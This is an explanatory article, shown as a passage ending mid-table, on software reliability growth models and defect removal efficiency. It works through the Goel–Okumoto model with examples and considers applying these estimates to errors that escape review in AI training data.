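# Estimating escaped defects from discovery curves: software reliability growth models and their use on AI training data

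## What is an escaped defect, and what does a discovery curve record?

A software reliability growth model is a statistical model that estimates how many mistakes remain in a program from the pace at which testers have been finding them. Software engineers have used such models since the early 1970s, mostly to help decide whether a product is ready to ship. The models use a running count of the distinct mistakes found and the amount of testing it took to find them. If testers are still finding new mistakes at the old pace, many probably remain, but if they now find them only rarely, there may be few left. Developers of AI models now face a similar problem with their training data, which sometimes still contains errors after it has been reviewed.

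### Defects, failures and escapes

Testers distinguish between errors, defects and failures, all of which are called "bugs" in everyday speech. A person makes an error, which leaves a defect in the product. When someone runs the code that contains the defect, it may cause a failure, meaning that the system does something it shouldn't or doesn't do something it should. *Certified Tester Foundation Level* (2024), the International Software Testing Qualifications Board (ISTQB) exam syllabus for new testers, describes this chain and states that some defects cause a failure every time the code runs, others do so only in particular circumstances, and some never do.

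Suppose a programmer writes a payroll program and forgets about 29 February. The defect is in the code from the first day, but nobody notices it until a leap year, when the program prints ten thousand wrong payslips in one night, so a single defect causes ten thousand failures. Karanta (2006), in *Methods and problems of software reliability estimation*, calls a fault "dormant" between failures and points out that how often it causes them depends on how people use the software. A firm that runs its payroll on the 25th of each month might use this program for decades without trouble.

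*Software Reliability Theory* (Lyu, 2002) allows "defect" to mean either the cause or the effect where the difference is not critical. It matters when counting what remains in a product, because every extra user adds to a count of failures but not to a count of defects. To count defects, somebody has to work out which reports share a cause. At Tandem Computers, which made machines for businesses that needed to run without interruption, developers read each problem report to decide whether it described something new. Wood (1996), in *Software Reliability Growth Models*, estimated that 30 to 40 percent of the reports filed during testing did not. Some came from people who had misunderstood what the software was meant to do, and others repeated a defect already on file. The developers called these reports "smoke". They had analyzed about half the reports within a week and 90 percent within two,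 so the most recent part of any Tandem defect count was provisional.

A defect escapes when it gets past a check that should have caught it. ASTQB's *Glossary of Software Testing Terms v3*, from the American member of the same testing board, defines an escaped defect as one that an earlier level of testing missed even though that level should find defects of its type. This can happen at any stage, but the last stage before release matters most. At Tandem, that was the quality assurance group's approval of the software for shipment. A defect still in the product after that approval has escaped, whether or not anyone ever finds it, so a list of known escapes gives only a lower bound on the total.

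Further testing leaves fewer defects undiscovered, but it cannot prove that none remain. This limit is part of the first general principle in the ISTQB syllabus, and it is why people want to estimate the number remaining. Wood gives the commercial reasons for wanting an estimate. The number of remaining defects is an upper limit on the number of distinct failures customers could encounter, so estimating it helps a company decide whether to ship and how many support staff it will need afterwards.

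### The discovery curve

A discovery curve plots the cumulative number of distinct defects found against time or effort. Its slope is the discovery rate, the number of new defects per week or per hour of testing. The figures below are invented and describe a team that tests one product for the same number of hours each week and fixes every defect as it turns up.

| Week | Test hours | New defects | Total found so far |
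|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 40 | 16 | 36 |
| 3 | 40 | 13 | 49 |
| 4 | 40 | 10 | 59 |
| 5 | 40 | 8 | 67 |
| 6 | 40 | 7 | 74 |
| 7 | 40 | 5 | 79 |
| 8 | 40 | 4 | 83 |

The running total climbs by less each week, so the curve starts steep and gradually flattens.

A falling discovery rate suggests that few defects remain because each defect found and fixed leaves one fewer to find. If the testers look equally hard every week and each remaining defect has the same chance of being found, the number found in a week is proportional to the number still in the product. The testers found 20 new defects in week 1 and 4 in week 8, so about a fifth of the original defects should have remained at the start of week 8. The 79 found by then would be the other four fifths, which puts the original total at about 99. The testers had found 83 by the end of week 8, which would leave about 16.

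Nobody has seen those 16 defects. The number follows from the two assumptions, and a curve can flatten when either one is false. Testers may have put in fewer hours. The easy defects may be gone, leaving only hard-to-find ones. Or people may still be noticing defects but no longer reporting them. The curve can look much the same in all these cases.

The first of these is the easiest to guard against, by plotting effort instead of calendar time on the horizontal axis. According to Lyu, everyone who modeled software reliability up to 1975 used calendar time. John Musa of Bell Laboratories then proposed execution time, the processor time the software spends running, arguing that it measures how hard the tests work the program. The number of tests run is a poor substitute because tests differ too much. Wood mentions test suites at Tandem that ran 100 tests in an hour and more sophisticated tests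 that took 24 hours each and were more likely to find a defect. For a dataset, effort might be the number of items reviewers have re-read or the hours they spent on them.

Actual records are also less smooth than the invented table. A small example in Lyu records 24 failures over 72 hours of testing. The counts for successive eight-hour periods are 4, 4, 3, 5, 3, 2, 1, 1, 1. They clearly decline overall, but the fourth period had the most failures, so anyone watching at hour 32 would have had good reason to think that the software was not improving. We need some account of chance to judge how much a single count should change our minds.

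### Chance, and how to fit a curve to it

Software reliability models treat the time of a failure as random, even though a program given the same input in the same state will normally do the same thing. Norman Schneidewind, who began working on the subject for the US Navy in 1971, recalled early critics raising this objection in an interview included in *The First 50 Years of Software Reliability Engineering* (Cusick, 2019). He answered that most programs are so large, and accept so many possible inputs, that the time of failure is effectively random to anyone without complete knowledge of the program and its inputs.

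The usual description of such events is a Poisson process. This is a mathematical model of things that turn up at unpredictable moments but with a definite average frequency, such as calls to a switchboard. The average does not fix the count in any one hour. It fixes the probability of each possible count, and Hong, Lian and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, give the formula. If the expected number of events in an interval is Λ, then the probability of seeing exactly *d* of them is

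Λ^*d* × e^(−Λ) / *d*!

where *d*! means 1 × 2 × … × *d*, and e is the constant 2.718…

If a team finds an average of four new defects a week, it will find exactly four in only about 20 percent of weeks and between two and six in about 80 percent. So a week with six defects after a week with four is weak evidence that anything has changed.

The simplest Poisson process has a constant average rate, which does not suit a product that people are repairing. Reliability models therefore mostly use a nonhomogeneous Poisson process, in which the expected rate changes over time, here usually downwards. Counts in separate intervals are independent, so once the expected rates are given, an unusually high or low count on Monday does not change the probabilities for Tuesday.

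The team knows the counts and has to estimate the expected rates from them. The standard method is maximum likelihood, which chooses the values of the unknown quantities that make the observed data most probable. Say the team found four defects in a week and wants to estimate the underlying average. With an average of two, the formula gives a 9 percent chance of seeing exactly four defects. With an average of eight, the chance is 6 percent. With an average of four, it is 20 percent, which is higher than for any other average, so four is the maximum likelihood estimate.

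The procedure is the same for a whole discovery curve, but there is more than one unknown. The basic models have two unknowns, which are the number of defects at the start and how quickly each one tends to be found. For any trial pair of values, a computer calculates the probability of each week's count and multiplies these probabilities together, which is valid if the counts are independent. It then searches for the pair that gives the largest product. The resulting estimates always look precise, but Pai (2002), in *A Survey of Software Reliability Models*, warns that they can be unstable or incorrect when there is little data.

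### Where the models came from

Lyu traces the idea to a model that Northrop Aircraft developed in 1956 for complex systems whose engineers kept correcting the design as faults appeared. G. R. Hudson probably wrote the first software model in 1967, in an internal System Development Corporation memo that few people saw. The first published software models came in 1971, from Zygmund Jelinski and Paul Moranda and, independently, from Martin Shooman. Jelinski and Moranda were working on the Navy Tactical Data System, a shipboard system that tracked targets. According to the account in Cusick, contractors often told the early researchers that their software did not fail.

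The Jelinski-Moranda model, from *Software reliability Research* (Jelinski and Moranda, 1972), assumes that a program starts with a fixed number of defects, each equally likely to cause the next failure, and that programmers remove each defect as soon as it causes a failure, without introducing another. *Time-Dependent Error-Detection Rate Model for Software Reliability and Other Performance Measures* (Goel and Okumoto, 1979) instead models defect discovery as a nonhomogeneous Poisson process. The number of defects that unlimited testing would find is then random, and the model uses its expected value. Pai shows that the two models give the same average curve, which approaches a ceiling exponentially. Many variants followed, and by the end of the 1990s researchers had published more than a hundred models.

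### Approved training data

AI models learn from examples, and developers commonly check these examples before using them. An example may be a question with its correct answer, a piece of writing with a person's rating, or a pair of answers with a preference label, which records which one someone judged better. Training data may also include reward checks, which are small programs that score a model's attempts at a task so that training can reinforce the attempts that score well. A second person, a program or another AI model may check each item, and items that pass join the approved set.

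A training item can pass review with a wrong answer. For example, a question might ask how many days there are from 3 March to 3 April, counting both dates. The writer subtracts one date from the other and stores the answer 31. A reviewer does the same subtraction and approves the item. The correct answer is 32, so training will reward a model for answering 31 and penalize it for answering 32. This is an escaped defect in the same sense as the one in the payroll program, because the mistake is still in the product after the review that should have caught it.

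A software defect sometimes causes a failure that a customer reports, but a wrong answer in a training set doesn't crash anything. Someone has to reread the item or wonder why a capable model keeps giving a different answer from the stored one. Errors are therefore found only as fast as people or programs look for them, and a team that doesn't record how much it searched can't plot the errors it found against effort.

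Researchers have already applied growth models to AI systems in operation. In a review, Hong and colleagues describe an analysis of self-driving cars tested in California between December 2017 and November 2019. The events were disengagements, in which the system or the backup driver determined that a human had to take over, and effort was measured in miles driven. The estimated rate per thousand miles fell over time for Waymo, Cruise and Pony AI, and stayed level for Zoox. These are counts of failures, and the cars' software kept changing during the testing. Hong and colleagues also caution that an AI algorithm may contain errors that nobody can remove, in which case the failure rate would level off above zero however long testing continued. Whoever finds a wrong label can usually correct it or discard the item, so in that respect a training set resembles ordinary software more closely than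 a trained model does.

The analogy is good enough to justify asking whether the same reasoning can estimate how many errors remain in approved training data, given a log of the mistakes found after approval and of the effort spent finding them.

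## What does defect removal efficiency measure, and what does it miss?

The simplest measure of escaped defects needs two counts and no curve. Defect removal efficiency is the share of a product's known defects that its developers removed before release:

defect removal efficiency = defects removed before release ÷ (defects removed before release + defects reported in a fixed period afterwards)

The fixed period is usually 90 days. IBM developed the ratio around 1970, according to a 2017 article by Capers Jones in Project Performance International's *Systems Engineering Newsletter*. Jones, a consultant who worked at IBM in the 1970s, has promoted it ever since. He recalls in *Software Defect Origins and Removal Methods* that IBM at first counted customers' reports for six months. Software updates tended to arrive before the six months ended, which made the count hard to control, and IBM shortened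 the period to 90 days in 1984.

Suppose developers remove 900 defects before release and customers report 50 in the first 90 days. The measured defect removal efficiency is 900/950, or 94.7 percent. If 200 defects actually escaped and customers reported only a quarter of them, the true efficiency is 900/1,100, or 81.8 percent.

The developers know the numerator on the day they ship, but the denominator grows as long as people keep reporting defects, so the ratio for any one product can only fall. A team could estimate the 150 missing defects from a fitted curve, but the standard ratio leaves them out.

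### Stage by stage

Teams also calculate the ratio for each check a product goes through. The table below splits the same 900 defects among an inspection, in which people read the code; a unit test, which runs small pieces of the program separately; and a system test, which runs the whole program. The table assumes all the defects were there from the start.

| Stage | Defects found | Found here or later | Measured efficiency | Efficiency if 200 escaped |
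|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection | 600 | 950 | 63.2% | 54.5% |
| Unit test | 200 | 350 | 57.1% | 40.0% |
| System test | 100 | 150 | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| All three | 900 | 950 | 94.7% | 81.8% |

A stage's efficiency is the share of the remaining defects that it finds. Of the three stages, the system test has the highest measured efficiency and the lowest true efficiency. All three stages missed the 150 unreported defects, but counting them lowers the system test's efficiency the most, because it came last and had the fewest known defects to find.

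Developers add new defects as they work. *Defect Removal Metrics*, a set of teaching slides from the Rochester Institute of Technology, accounts for this by tracing each defect to the stage where it arose. In its invented example, a requirements review finds 5 of 15 defects, leaving 10. Design work adds 38 more, so 48 defects are present at the design review. That review finds 16 of them, or 33 percent.

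### Jones's averages, and where they come from

Most of the widely quoted values of the ratio come from Jones. Jones (2011), in *Software Defect Removal Efficiency*, put the US average at about 85 percent, based on more than 13,000 projects. The lowest value was below 80 percent and the highest about 99. The same article gives ranges for individual activities, including static analysis, in which a program scans the code without running it:

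| Activity | Lowest | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal code inspection | 60% | 85% | 96% |
| Static analysis | 65% | 85% | 95% |
| Unit testing (manual) | 15% | 38% | 50% |
| System testing | 27% | 42% | 55% |

On these figures, a typical test misses more than half of the defects present, and Jones concludes that companies can't get above 95 percent by testing alone. In *Software Industry Goals for the Years 2014 through 2018*, Jones (2014) put the average at the time below 90 percent and set a target of more than 99.5 percent. The 2017 newsletter article gives 91 percent for large systems of poor quality and 98.5 percent for those of high quality. The poor systems in that article do better than the average project did in 2011. Software may have improved, but it is hard to tell because the two figures describe different groups of projects.

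According to *Sources of Software Benchmarks* (Jones, 2013), Jones gathered most of the data through on-site interviews with project teams, much of it under non-disclosure agreements. The clients who paid for the studies were mainly organizations with more than 500 software staff, and about 90 percent of the data came from the United States. Clients receive data from the collection, while everyone else has to rely on books, articles and samples that Jones provides on request.

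Kappelman (2011) circulated an earlier edition of the same catalog in *Benchmark sources from Capers Jones*. Jones's collection grew from about 13,500 projects in August 2011 to about 15,600 in February 2013. Both editions give a rate of 5 to 10 new projects a month, which would account for fewer than 200 of the roughly 2,100 added. Jones's entry doesn't explain the difference.

Outsiders have found problems in the part of Jones's data they can see. *Facts and Figures in Software Engineering Research (Part 2)*, from the software-testing consultancy DevelopSense, compares slides of "U.S. averages" from talks that Jones gave between 2000 and 2013. Every number in the table stayed the same throughout, although the titles of several talks described them as covering the state of the art in that year. The slides list "defect potentials", which one edition of Jones's book *Applied Software Measurement*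 defines as the number of defects found and the next edition defines as the probable number.

The Shape of Code's *Applied Software Measurement*, a blog post about the same book, argues that Jones calculated the defect totals in one table from the length of the programs. The table covers ten versions of one telephone switching system, each in a different programming language. The table supports this argument, since coding defects come to exactly 20 per thousand lines in all ten versions and real counts would vary.

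The 2011 article also contains an error. Its table follows 5,000 defects through four rounds of testing, assuming that 7 percent of repairs introduce a new defect. Those new defects should add to the number remaining, but the table subtracts them in three of the four rounds. It ends with 613 defects delivered to customers instead of the roughly 835 that the stated assumptions give.

*A literature survey of the quality economics of defect-detection techniques* (2016) pooled published studies of inspections and reviews and found that they caught about 30 percent of defects on average, with a huge range. That is half of Jones's minimum for formal code inspections. The survey didn't separate different kinds of inspection, so some of the gap may come from including less formal ones. Still, it seems safest to treat Jones's averages as an experienced consultant's estimates.

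### What else moves the ratio

Even a carefully measured ratio depends on how long defects are counted after release, as well as on how well the developers removed them. The International Software Benchmarking Standards Group (ISBSG) counts defects for only 30 days after release. Jones finds that 90-day counts are four to five times as large, because customers spend much of the first month installing the software and learning to use it. In his example, developers find 90 defects and customers report 2 in the first month, for a ratio of 97.8 percent. By day 90 the customers have reported 10, and the ratio is 90 percent.

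The 90-day cutoff is also arbitrary. Jones writes that the window usually catches less than half of the defects that customers report in the first year. At that rate, the product in the example would have more than 20 reports after a year and a ratio below 82 percent. In *Software Quality Metrics Overview*, a chapter from a textbook on software quality, Kan writes that it takes four years to find more than 95 percent of an operating system's defects, and that people normally find most defects in applications within two years.

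The number of users affects measured efficiency at least as much. For an ordinary business application, Jones expects about 6 reported defects after three months with 10 users, 12 with 100 users and 24 with 1,000. If the developers had removed 90 defects before release, the program's removal efficiency would be 93.8 percent with 10 users, 88.2 percent with 100 and 78.9 percent with 1,000.

Slow adoption has the same effect. DevelopSense describes a company whose managers tracked escapes for six months after each release. The company's customers were large corporations that typically took about a year to start a pilot and up to two years to deploy an update fully. Many reports therefore arrived long after the window had closed and the developers had moved to other projects. The testers knew this and grew cynical about the measure.

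In *Enhancing Defect Removal Efficiency Using Adoption Rate for Released Products*, Krishnan tries to correct for both problems by multiplying the ratio by an adoption rate, which combines the number of customers with the time since release. Krishnan acknowledges that the result is no longer a percentage. It also mixes quality with popularity, so a product with an efficiency of 90 percent and an adoption rate of 2 would score the same as one with an efficiency of 60 percent and a rate of 3.

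Developers can also raise the ratio by finding trivial defects early. Suppose the team with 900 removed defects and 50 reported ones runs a spell-checker over the help pages before release and fixes 500 typing mistakes. Its ratio rises from 94.7 to 96.6 percent, but customers still run into the same 50 defects. If the team had left the typing mistakes in, customers would have reported few of them, so most would never have entered the count. RIT advises teams to filter out minor and cosmetic defects for this reason.

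The ratio also ignores severity, so a misspelled menu counts as much as a fault that wipes a customer's records. Jones's 2017 article partly addresses this by listing high-severity defects separately. In its example of a poor-quality large system, they make up 689 of the 4,590 delivered defects. But even an accurate defect count may be a poor guide to what customers experience. *Interval quality* (2008) compared six releases of a large telecommunications system and found that when a release had more defects for its size, each customer tended to be less likely to see a failure soon after release.

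Poor records before release lower the ratio. Jones (2012), in *Software Quality Metrics*, notes that many companies start counting defects only when testing starts, so they miss those found in the requirements and design. Elsewhere he estimates that company records leave out more than 70 percent of the defects found internally. If the team in our example had logged only 270 of the 900 defects it found before release, its ratio would be 270/320, or 84.4 percent, and it could raise that by about ten points just by keeping better records.

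### Why people use it anyway

Defenders of the ratio mostly stress that it is cheap to measure and that the alternative is often no measurement. In *Software Defect Removal Efficiency*, an earlier article with the same title as the 2011 one, Jones (1996) calls it a "rather simple metric" and says that managers and engineers at the best companies know their own figures. That doesn't show that measuring the ratio made those companies good, since well-run companies probably measure many things. In *More facts and figures from Capers Jones*, Kelly reports that Jones concedes that less than 1 percent of the necessary data exists, but answers critics by asking whether they have anything better.

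A biased measure can still be useful for comparing similar releases. Suppose a company removes 900 defects from each of two releases, and customers report 50 from the first and 25 from the second. The measured ratios are 94.7 and 97.3 percent. If customers reported a quarter of the escapes both times, the true ratios are 81.8 and 90 percent. Both measured figures are too high, but they rank the releases correctly. This works if the releases have similar customers and the company uses the same reporting window and definition of a defect for both. Kan gives similar advice about defect rates in general, which is to compare a product with the company's own history and be very wary of comparing it with another company's.

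Past ratios also allow a rough forecast. If earlier releases had ratios of about 90 percent and the team has removed 900 defects from the new one, it can expect customers to report about 100 in the first 90 days. RIT notes that, to many people's surprise, finding lots of defects in testing usually means that lots are left. But the forecast is reliable only if the testers caught the usual share. If they found 900 because they tested more thoroughly than before, the forecast will be too high. RIT also recommends giving the raw counts, such as 32/77, alongside or instead of a percentage, because the numbers for a single project are often too small to support firm conclusions.

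### The same ratio for reviewed data

For training data, approval takes the place of release. The ratio is the number of errors reviewers caught before approval, divided by that number plus the number people have reported since. If reviewers caught 900 wrong answers and people have since reported 50 more, the ratio is again 94.7 percent.

The problem of few users is worse here, because people rarely find wrong answers unless they look for them. If nobody checks the answers again after approval, the ratio is 900/900, or 100 percent, however many errors got through.

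A team that keeps adding data can even see its score rise after it stops checking the data it has approved. Suppose it approves one batch a month, and its reviewers catch 900 errors in each. After approving the first batch, the team rereads part of it and finds 50 more errors, then stops rereading. Its cumulative score is 94.7 percent after one batch, 97.3 percent after two and 99.4 percent after ten, although the reviewers have not improved.

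A 90-day window wouldn't prevent this. A better substitute would be a fixed amount of checking, such as having equally careful readers reread the same share of every batch, chosen at random. The ratio would still be too high, since most of each batch wouldn't be reread, but the team could compare batches.

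## How does the Goel–Okumoto model turn a slowing rate into a number?

The Goel–Okumoto model uses how fast testers are finding new defects, and how quickly that rate is falling, to estimate how many remain. It is an exact version of the rough calculation that put the invented team's remaining defects at about 16 after eight weeks. *Important Milestones in Software Reliability Modeling*, by Gokhale, Marinos and Trivedi, describes it as one of the most influential models of its kind, and people still use it. *Evaluation of a Foundational Model and Stochastic Models* (2025), a paper on forecasting outages of machine-learning services, gives the same derivation.

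### What the model assumes

The model assumes that defects are independent, so finding one doesn't change the chance of finding another. This assumption fails when one defect hides others. If a payroll program crashes whenever someone opens the overtime screen, testers can't find other defects on that screen until a programmer fixes the crash.

The model assumes that testers are equally likely to find any of the remaining defects at any moment. In practice, they are much more likely to find a misspelled heading on the login page than a mistake that matters only on 29 February. When defects differ this much, testers find the easy ones early, the curve flattens, and the fitted total tends to be too low. *A Survey of Software Reliability Modeling and Estimation* (Farr, 1983) also lists the assumption that all errors are equally severe, but the calculation doesn't use severity.

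The model rests on the assumption that programmers fix each defect as soon as testers find it and never introduce another. Karanta notes that this assumption has attracted considerable criticism. Slow fixes do little harm if the team merges repeat reports, because the curve then includes only distinct defects. New defects matter more, although a small, steady share of bad fixes leaves the shape of the curve unchanged. If 7 percent of fixes introduce a new defect, a product that starts with 100 defects will eventually yield about 108, and the model will estimate this total rather than the original 100. The true share may be lower than 7 percent. According to Farr, John Musa found that programmers removed a net 0.94 to 1.00 defects per failure in the programs he studied.

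Finally, the model assumes steady effort, with the same amount of testing in every unit of time. A team whose hours vary can satisfy this by measuring time in test hours. Changes in skill are harder to correct for. Gokhale and colleagues point out that testers don't know a product well at first, so they may find defects slowly, then faster, then slowly again as defects run out. The basic model can't represent the early rise. The estimate will also be a poor guide to what customers will find unless testers use the software much as customers will.

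### From the assumptions to a curve

Let *m*(*t*) be the expected number of defects found by time *t*, and let *a* be the expected number that unlimited testing would find. On average, *a* − *m* defects remain. In a very short time d*t*, testers have a probability *b* × d*t* of finding each of them, so they find *b*(*a* − *m*) × d*t* defects on average. Dividing by d*t* gives the discovery rate:

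d*m*/d*t* = *b*(*a* − *m*)

The number remaining therefore shrinks at a rate proportional to its own size, like a radioactive substance. All *a* defects remain at the start, so the expected number remaining at time *t* is *a* × e^(−*bt*). The rest have been found:

*m*(*t*) = *a*(1 − e^(−*bt*))

The discovery rate is *b* times the number remaining, or *ab* × e^(−*bt*). Turning this around gives the result that makes the model useful:

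expected remaining defects = current discovery rate ÷ *b*

The discovery rate alone doesn't show how many defects remain. Four new defects a week could come from 20 defects that each have a one-in-five chance of turning up in a given week, or from 400 that each have a one-in-a-hundred chance. With 20 defects, the rate would halve in about three weeks, while with 400 it would take 69. The model estimates *b* from this decline, so it can't do so until the rate has clearly started to fall.

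The total *a* includes only the defects that this way of testing would eventually find. If no test involves a leap year, *a* does not include the 29 February mistake, however long testing lasts.

### What the curve predicts

Fitting the model to all eight of the invented team's weekly counts by maximum likelihood gives *a* = 99.2 and *b* = 0.226 per week. The earlier estimate of 99, from the first and last weeks alone, was almost the same because the counts fall so smoothly. The table shows what the model implies at the end of week 8, where *x* is the length of the period ahead (one week).

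| Quantity | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery rate | *ab* × e^(−*bt*) | 3.7 a week |
| Expected remaining | *a* × e^(−*bt*) | 16 |
| Expected finds in the next *x* | *a* × e^(−*bt*) × (1 − e^(−*bx*)) | 3.3 |
| Chance of finding nothing in the next *x* | e^(−expected finds) | 4% |

The last row uses the Poisson formula for a count of zero. If week 9 passes without a new defect, the team should check whether people tested as much as usual before treating that as good news.

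The model also gives the testing time needed to reach a target. To bring the expected number remaining down to *r*, the team must test until

*t* = (1/*b*) × ln(*a*/*r*)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Getting down to five remaining defects takes 13.2 weeks in all, about five more than the team has done. Getting down to one takes 20.3 weeks. Each halving of the number remaining takes another three weeks, whether it removes eight defects or half a defect.

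A team may care more about having a quiet period after release. Farr gives the testing time needed for a probability *R* of finding nothing in the next *x* units:

*t* = (1/*b*) × ln[*a*(1 − e^(−*bx*)) ÷ ln(1/*R*)]

The hypothetical team would have to test for about 23 weeks to have a 90 percent chance of a week with no new defects, assuming that customers look for defects as hard in a week as the testers did. By then, the expected number of defects remaining would be about 0.5.

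A team can also set the target by cost. Okumoto and Goel worked out the rule in 1980, and Nagaraju and Fiondella restate it in *Online Optimal Release Time for Non-homogeneous Poisson Process Software Reliability Growth Model*. The team keeps testing until another week of testing costs as much as it is expected to save. If finding a defect before release saves $2,000 and a week of testing costs $4,000, the team should stop when the discovery rate falls to two defects a week, which happens after 10.7 weeks.

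Nagaraju and Fiondella tried the rule on a record of 397 faults, refitting the model as the data came in. The first release point it gave was 30,500 time units. Releasing then would have cost 21 percent more than releasing at the best time, about 79,400. Waiting until 51,000 would have cut the excess to 0.3 percent. They calculated these costs as if the 397 recorded faults were all the faults there were, which they acknowledge is unlikely. Even so, the test shows why a team shouldn't stop testing at the first release point a fitted curve gives.

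### Two counts by hand

The estimate can be calculated by hand when the data cover two periods of equal effort. Suppose a team finds 60 defects in the first period and 40 in the second. The model assumes that each remaining defect has the same chance of being found in either period, so the counts should fall in proportion to the number remaining. The second count is two thirds of the first, so two thirds of the defects remained after the first period and the team had found one third. If 60 is a third of the total, the total is 180. The team has found 100, so 80 remain.

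The general formula, with *n*₁ and *n*₂ for the two counts, is

*a* = *n*₁² ÷ (*n*₁ − *n*₂)

Here that is 60² ÷ (60 − 40) = 3,600 ÷ 20 = 180. With two unknowns, the model can match any two counts exactly if the second count is smaller, so 180 is also the maximum likelihood estimate, and the close fit is no evidence for the model. A third period would provide some evidence. If the model is right, the team should find about one-third of the remaining 80, or 27, in that period.

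Fisheries biologists use the same formula to estimate fish populations, in a method called two-pass removal sampling. They close off a stretch of stream with nets, catch what fish they can, and keep those fish out of the water while they make a second pass with the same effort. If they catch 60 fish and then 40, they estimate that the stretch held 180. Removing a caught fish, like fixing a defect, prevents it from being counted twice. As with defects, the estimate will be too low if some fish are harder to find and the first pass takes mostly the easy ones.

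The formula fails when the second count is equal to or larger than the first. With counts of 60 and 60 it divides by zero, and with 60 and 70 it gives a total of minus 360. Such counts give no evidence that defects are running out, so they can't support a finite estimate.

### Fitting a longer record

Longer records need the full likelihood. Suppose testers find *n* defects at times *t*₁, *t*₂, … *t*ₙ and stop at time *T*. To get the likelihood, divide the testing into tiny slices of time. Each slice in which someone found a defect contributes the discovery rate at that moment, and the empty slices together contribute the chance of finding nothing in any of them. Jean (1998), in *Inference in nonhomogeneous Poisson process models, with applications to software reliability*, derives the likelihood this way. For the Goel–Okumoto model, its logarithm is

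*n* × ln(*ab*) − *b*(*t*₁ + *t*₂ + … + *t*ₙ) − *a*(1 − e^(−*bT*))

The values of *a* and *b* that make this largest satisfy two equations, in which *t̄* is the average of the discovery times:

*a* = *n* ÷ (1 − e^(−*bT*))

1/*b* = *t̄* + *T* ÷ (e^(*bT*) − 1)

The equation for *a* makes the curve pass through the number of defects actually found by time *T*. In the other equation, 1/*b* is the average time it would take to find a defect if testing never stopped. The observed average *t̄* is shorter because it leaves out defects that would have been found after *T*, and the extra term adds the difference. A computer finds *b* by trial and error, then uses it to calculate *a*.

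Many teams know only how many defects they found in each week or month. Call the count for period *i* *f*ᵢ, and let the period run from *t*ᵢ₋₁ to *t*ᵢ, with the last one ending at *T*. The equation for *a* is the same as before, with the sum of the counts in place of *n*. Farr gives the equation for *b*:

Σ *f*ᵢ × (*t*ᵢe^(−*bt*ᵢ) − *t*ᵢ₋₁e^(−*bt*ᵢ₋₁)) ÷ (e^(−*bt*ᵢ₋₁) − e^(−*bt*ᵢ)) = *aT*e^(−*bT*)

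where Σ means adding up over all the periods. This is the equation behind the estimates for the eight-week example.

Jean shows that a set of discovery times gives a finite, positive estimate if and only if the average time falls in the first half of the testing period. If testers found defects at a constant rate, the average would be close to the midpoint, so an earlier average suggests a slowing rate. One of Jean's data sets comes from a word processing system in use. The first 22 failures didn't meet the condition, and solving the equations anyway gave an estimated total of minus 6. The full record of 278 failures gave an estimated total of 402.

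Chance alone can prevent the model from giving a finite estimate, especially in small samples. Jean simulated data that followed the model perfectly and stopped each simulated test when it should have found half the defects. With 15 expected defects, 29 percent of the simulations gave no finite estimate, compared with 2 percent with 200 expected defects.

Jean also points out that no one can tell from a single debugging history whether the initial number of defects is fixed, as in the Jelinski–Moranda model, or random, as in Goel and Okumoto's. Someone would have to repeat the whole process many times from the start to find out. In practice, a team can read *a* as an estimate of the number of findable defects in its own product.

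### The Navy data

Goel and Okumoto tried their model on errors from the Naval Tactical Data System, the shipboard system that Jelinski and Moranda had studied. *Parameter Estimation of Jelinski-Moranda Model Based on Weighted Nonlinear Least Squares* (2015) reports 34 errors in total, of which 26 were found during development, 5 during testing and 3 in use. It also lists the number of days between successive errors for the first two stages.

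The 26 development errors took 250 days to find, and the average discovery came on day 95.8, well before the midpoint. Putting these numbers into the equations for exact times gives *b* = 0.0058 per day and *a* = 34.0. The model therefore estimates that eight errors remained after day 250, and people later found eight more.

Luck had a lot to do with this result. The same calculation on day 156, when the developers had just found their 23rd error, gives a total of 155. They then found no errors for three months, and by day 246 the estimate had dropped to 25. Three errors in the next four days raised the estimate to 34. A team making its forecast on day 246 would have expected two more errors instead of eight.

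The record is also in calendar days, so it doesn't show how much anyone tested during the three quiet months. If the developers were busy with something else, those months are a poor guide to the number of errors left. More than eight errors may have remained, since some may never have been found. One matching total is weak evidence for the model, and the jumps in the estimate are a better indication of what to expect from 26 errors.

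### Correcting the 90-day ratio

The same curve can correct defect removal efficiency for defects that customers haven't reported yet. Take the earlier example of 900 defects removed before release and 50 reported in the first 90 days. The clock now starts at release, so *a* is the number of escaped defects that customers would eventually report, and *b* is the rate at which they report each one. By time *T* they should have reported a share 1 − e^(−*bT*) of the total, so

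escaped defects = defects reported by time *T* ÷ (1 − e^(−*bT*))

If *b* is 0.096 a month, then after three months *bT* is 0.288 and customers have reported a quarter (0.25) of the escaped defects. They have reported 50, so the estimated total is 50 ÷ 0.25 = 200. Counting 200 escaped defects instead of 50 lowers the efficiency from 94.7 to 81.8 percent.

Three months of reports are rarely enough to estimate *b* well, because at such a slow rate the monthly counts hardly fall. If the 50 reports arrived as 18, 17 and 15, the maximum likelihood estimate of escaped defects would be about 211. If one of those reports had arrived in the third month instead of the first, making the counts 17, 17 and 16, the estimate would be about 580.

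Taking *b* from an earlier release that the company has followed for years is safer. If customers take four years to find 95 percent of the defects, as Kan's figures for operating systems suggest, *b* is about 0.062 a month and customers find only 17 percent of the defects in the 90-day window. The 50 reports would then imply about 293 escaped defects and an efficiency of 75 percent. This correction is valid only if the new release has similar customers who adopt it at a similar pace.

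New products also tend to break the assumption of steady effort. Under the model, the reporting rate starts at its highest and falls, so customers can never report more than three times as many defects in the first 90 days as in the first 30. Jones's 90-day counts are four to five times as large as the 30-day ones because the first month is slow, so a curve plotted against calendar time would have the wrong shape for the model. Plotting reports against total use, such as the number of active customers added up over the months, would account for the slow start.

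It wouldn't account for defects that differ in how easy they are to find. Jones expects the number of reports for a business application to double with each tenfold increase in users, from 6 with 10 users to 24 with 1,000. If total use is proportional to the number of users, a Goel–Okumoto curve through the figures for 10 and 100 users levels off at 12, half of what Jones expects with 1,000. Jones's numbers are rough estimates, but they fit a product with a few defects that almost everyone runs into and many more that only a large number of users will uncover.

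## How precise is the estimate, and how much does it depend on the model?

A small change in the counts can change the Goel–Okumoto estimate a lot. When a team found 60 defects in one period and 40 in the next, the two-count formula gave an estimated total of 180. The table shows the estimated totals for other second-period counts.

| First count | Second count | Estimated total | Estimated remaining |
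|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 35 | 144 | 49 |
| 60 | 40 | 180 | 80 |
| 60 | 45 | 240 | 135 |
| 60 | 50 | 360 | 250 |
| 60 | 55 | 720 | 605 |
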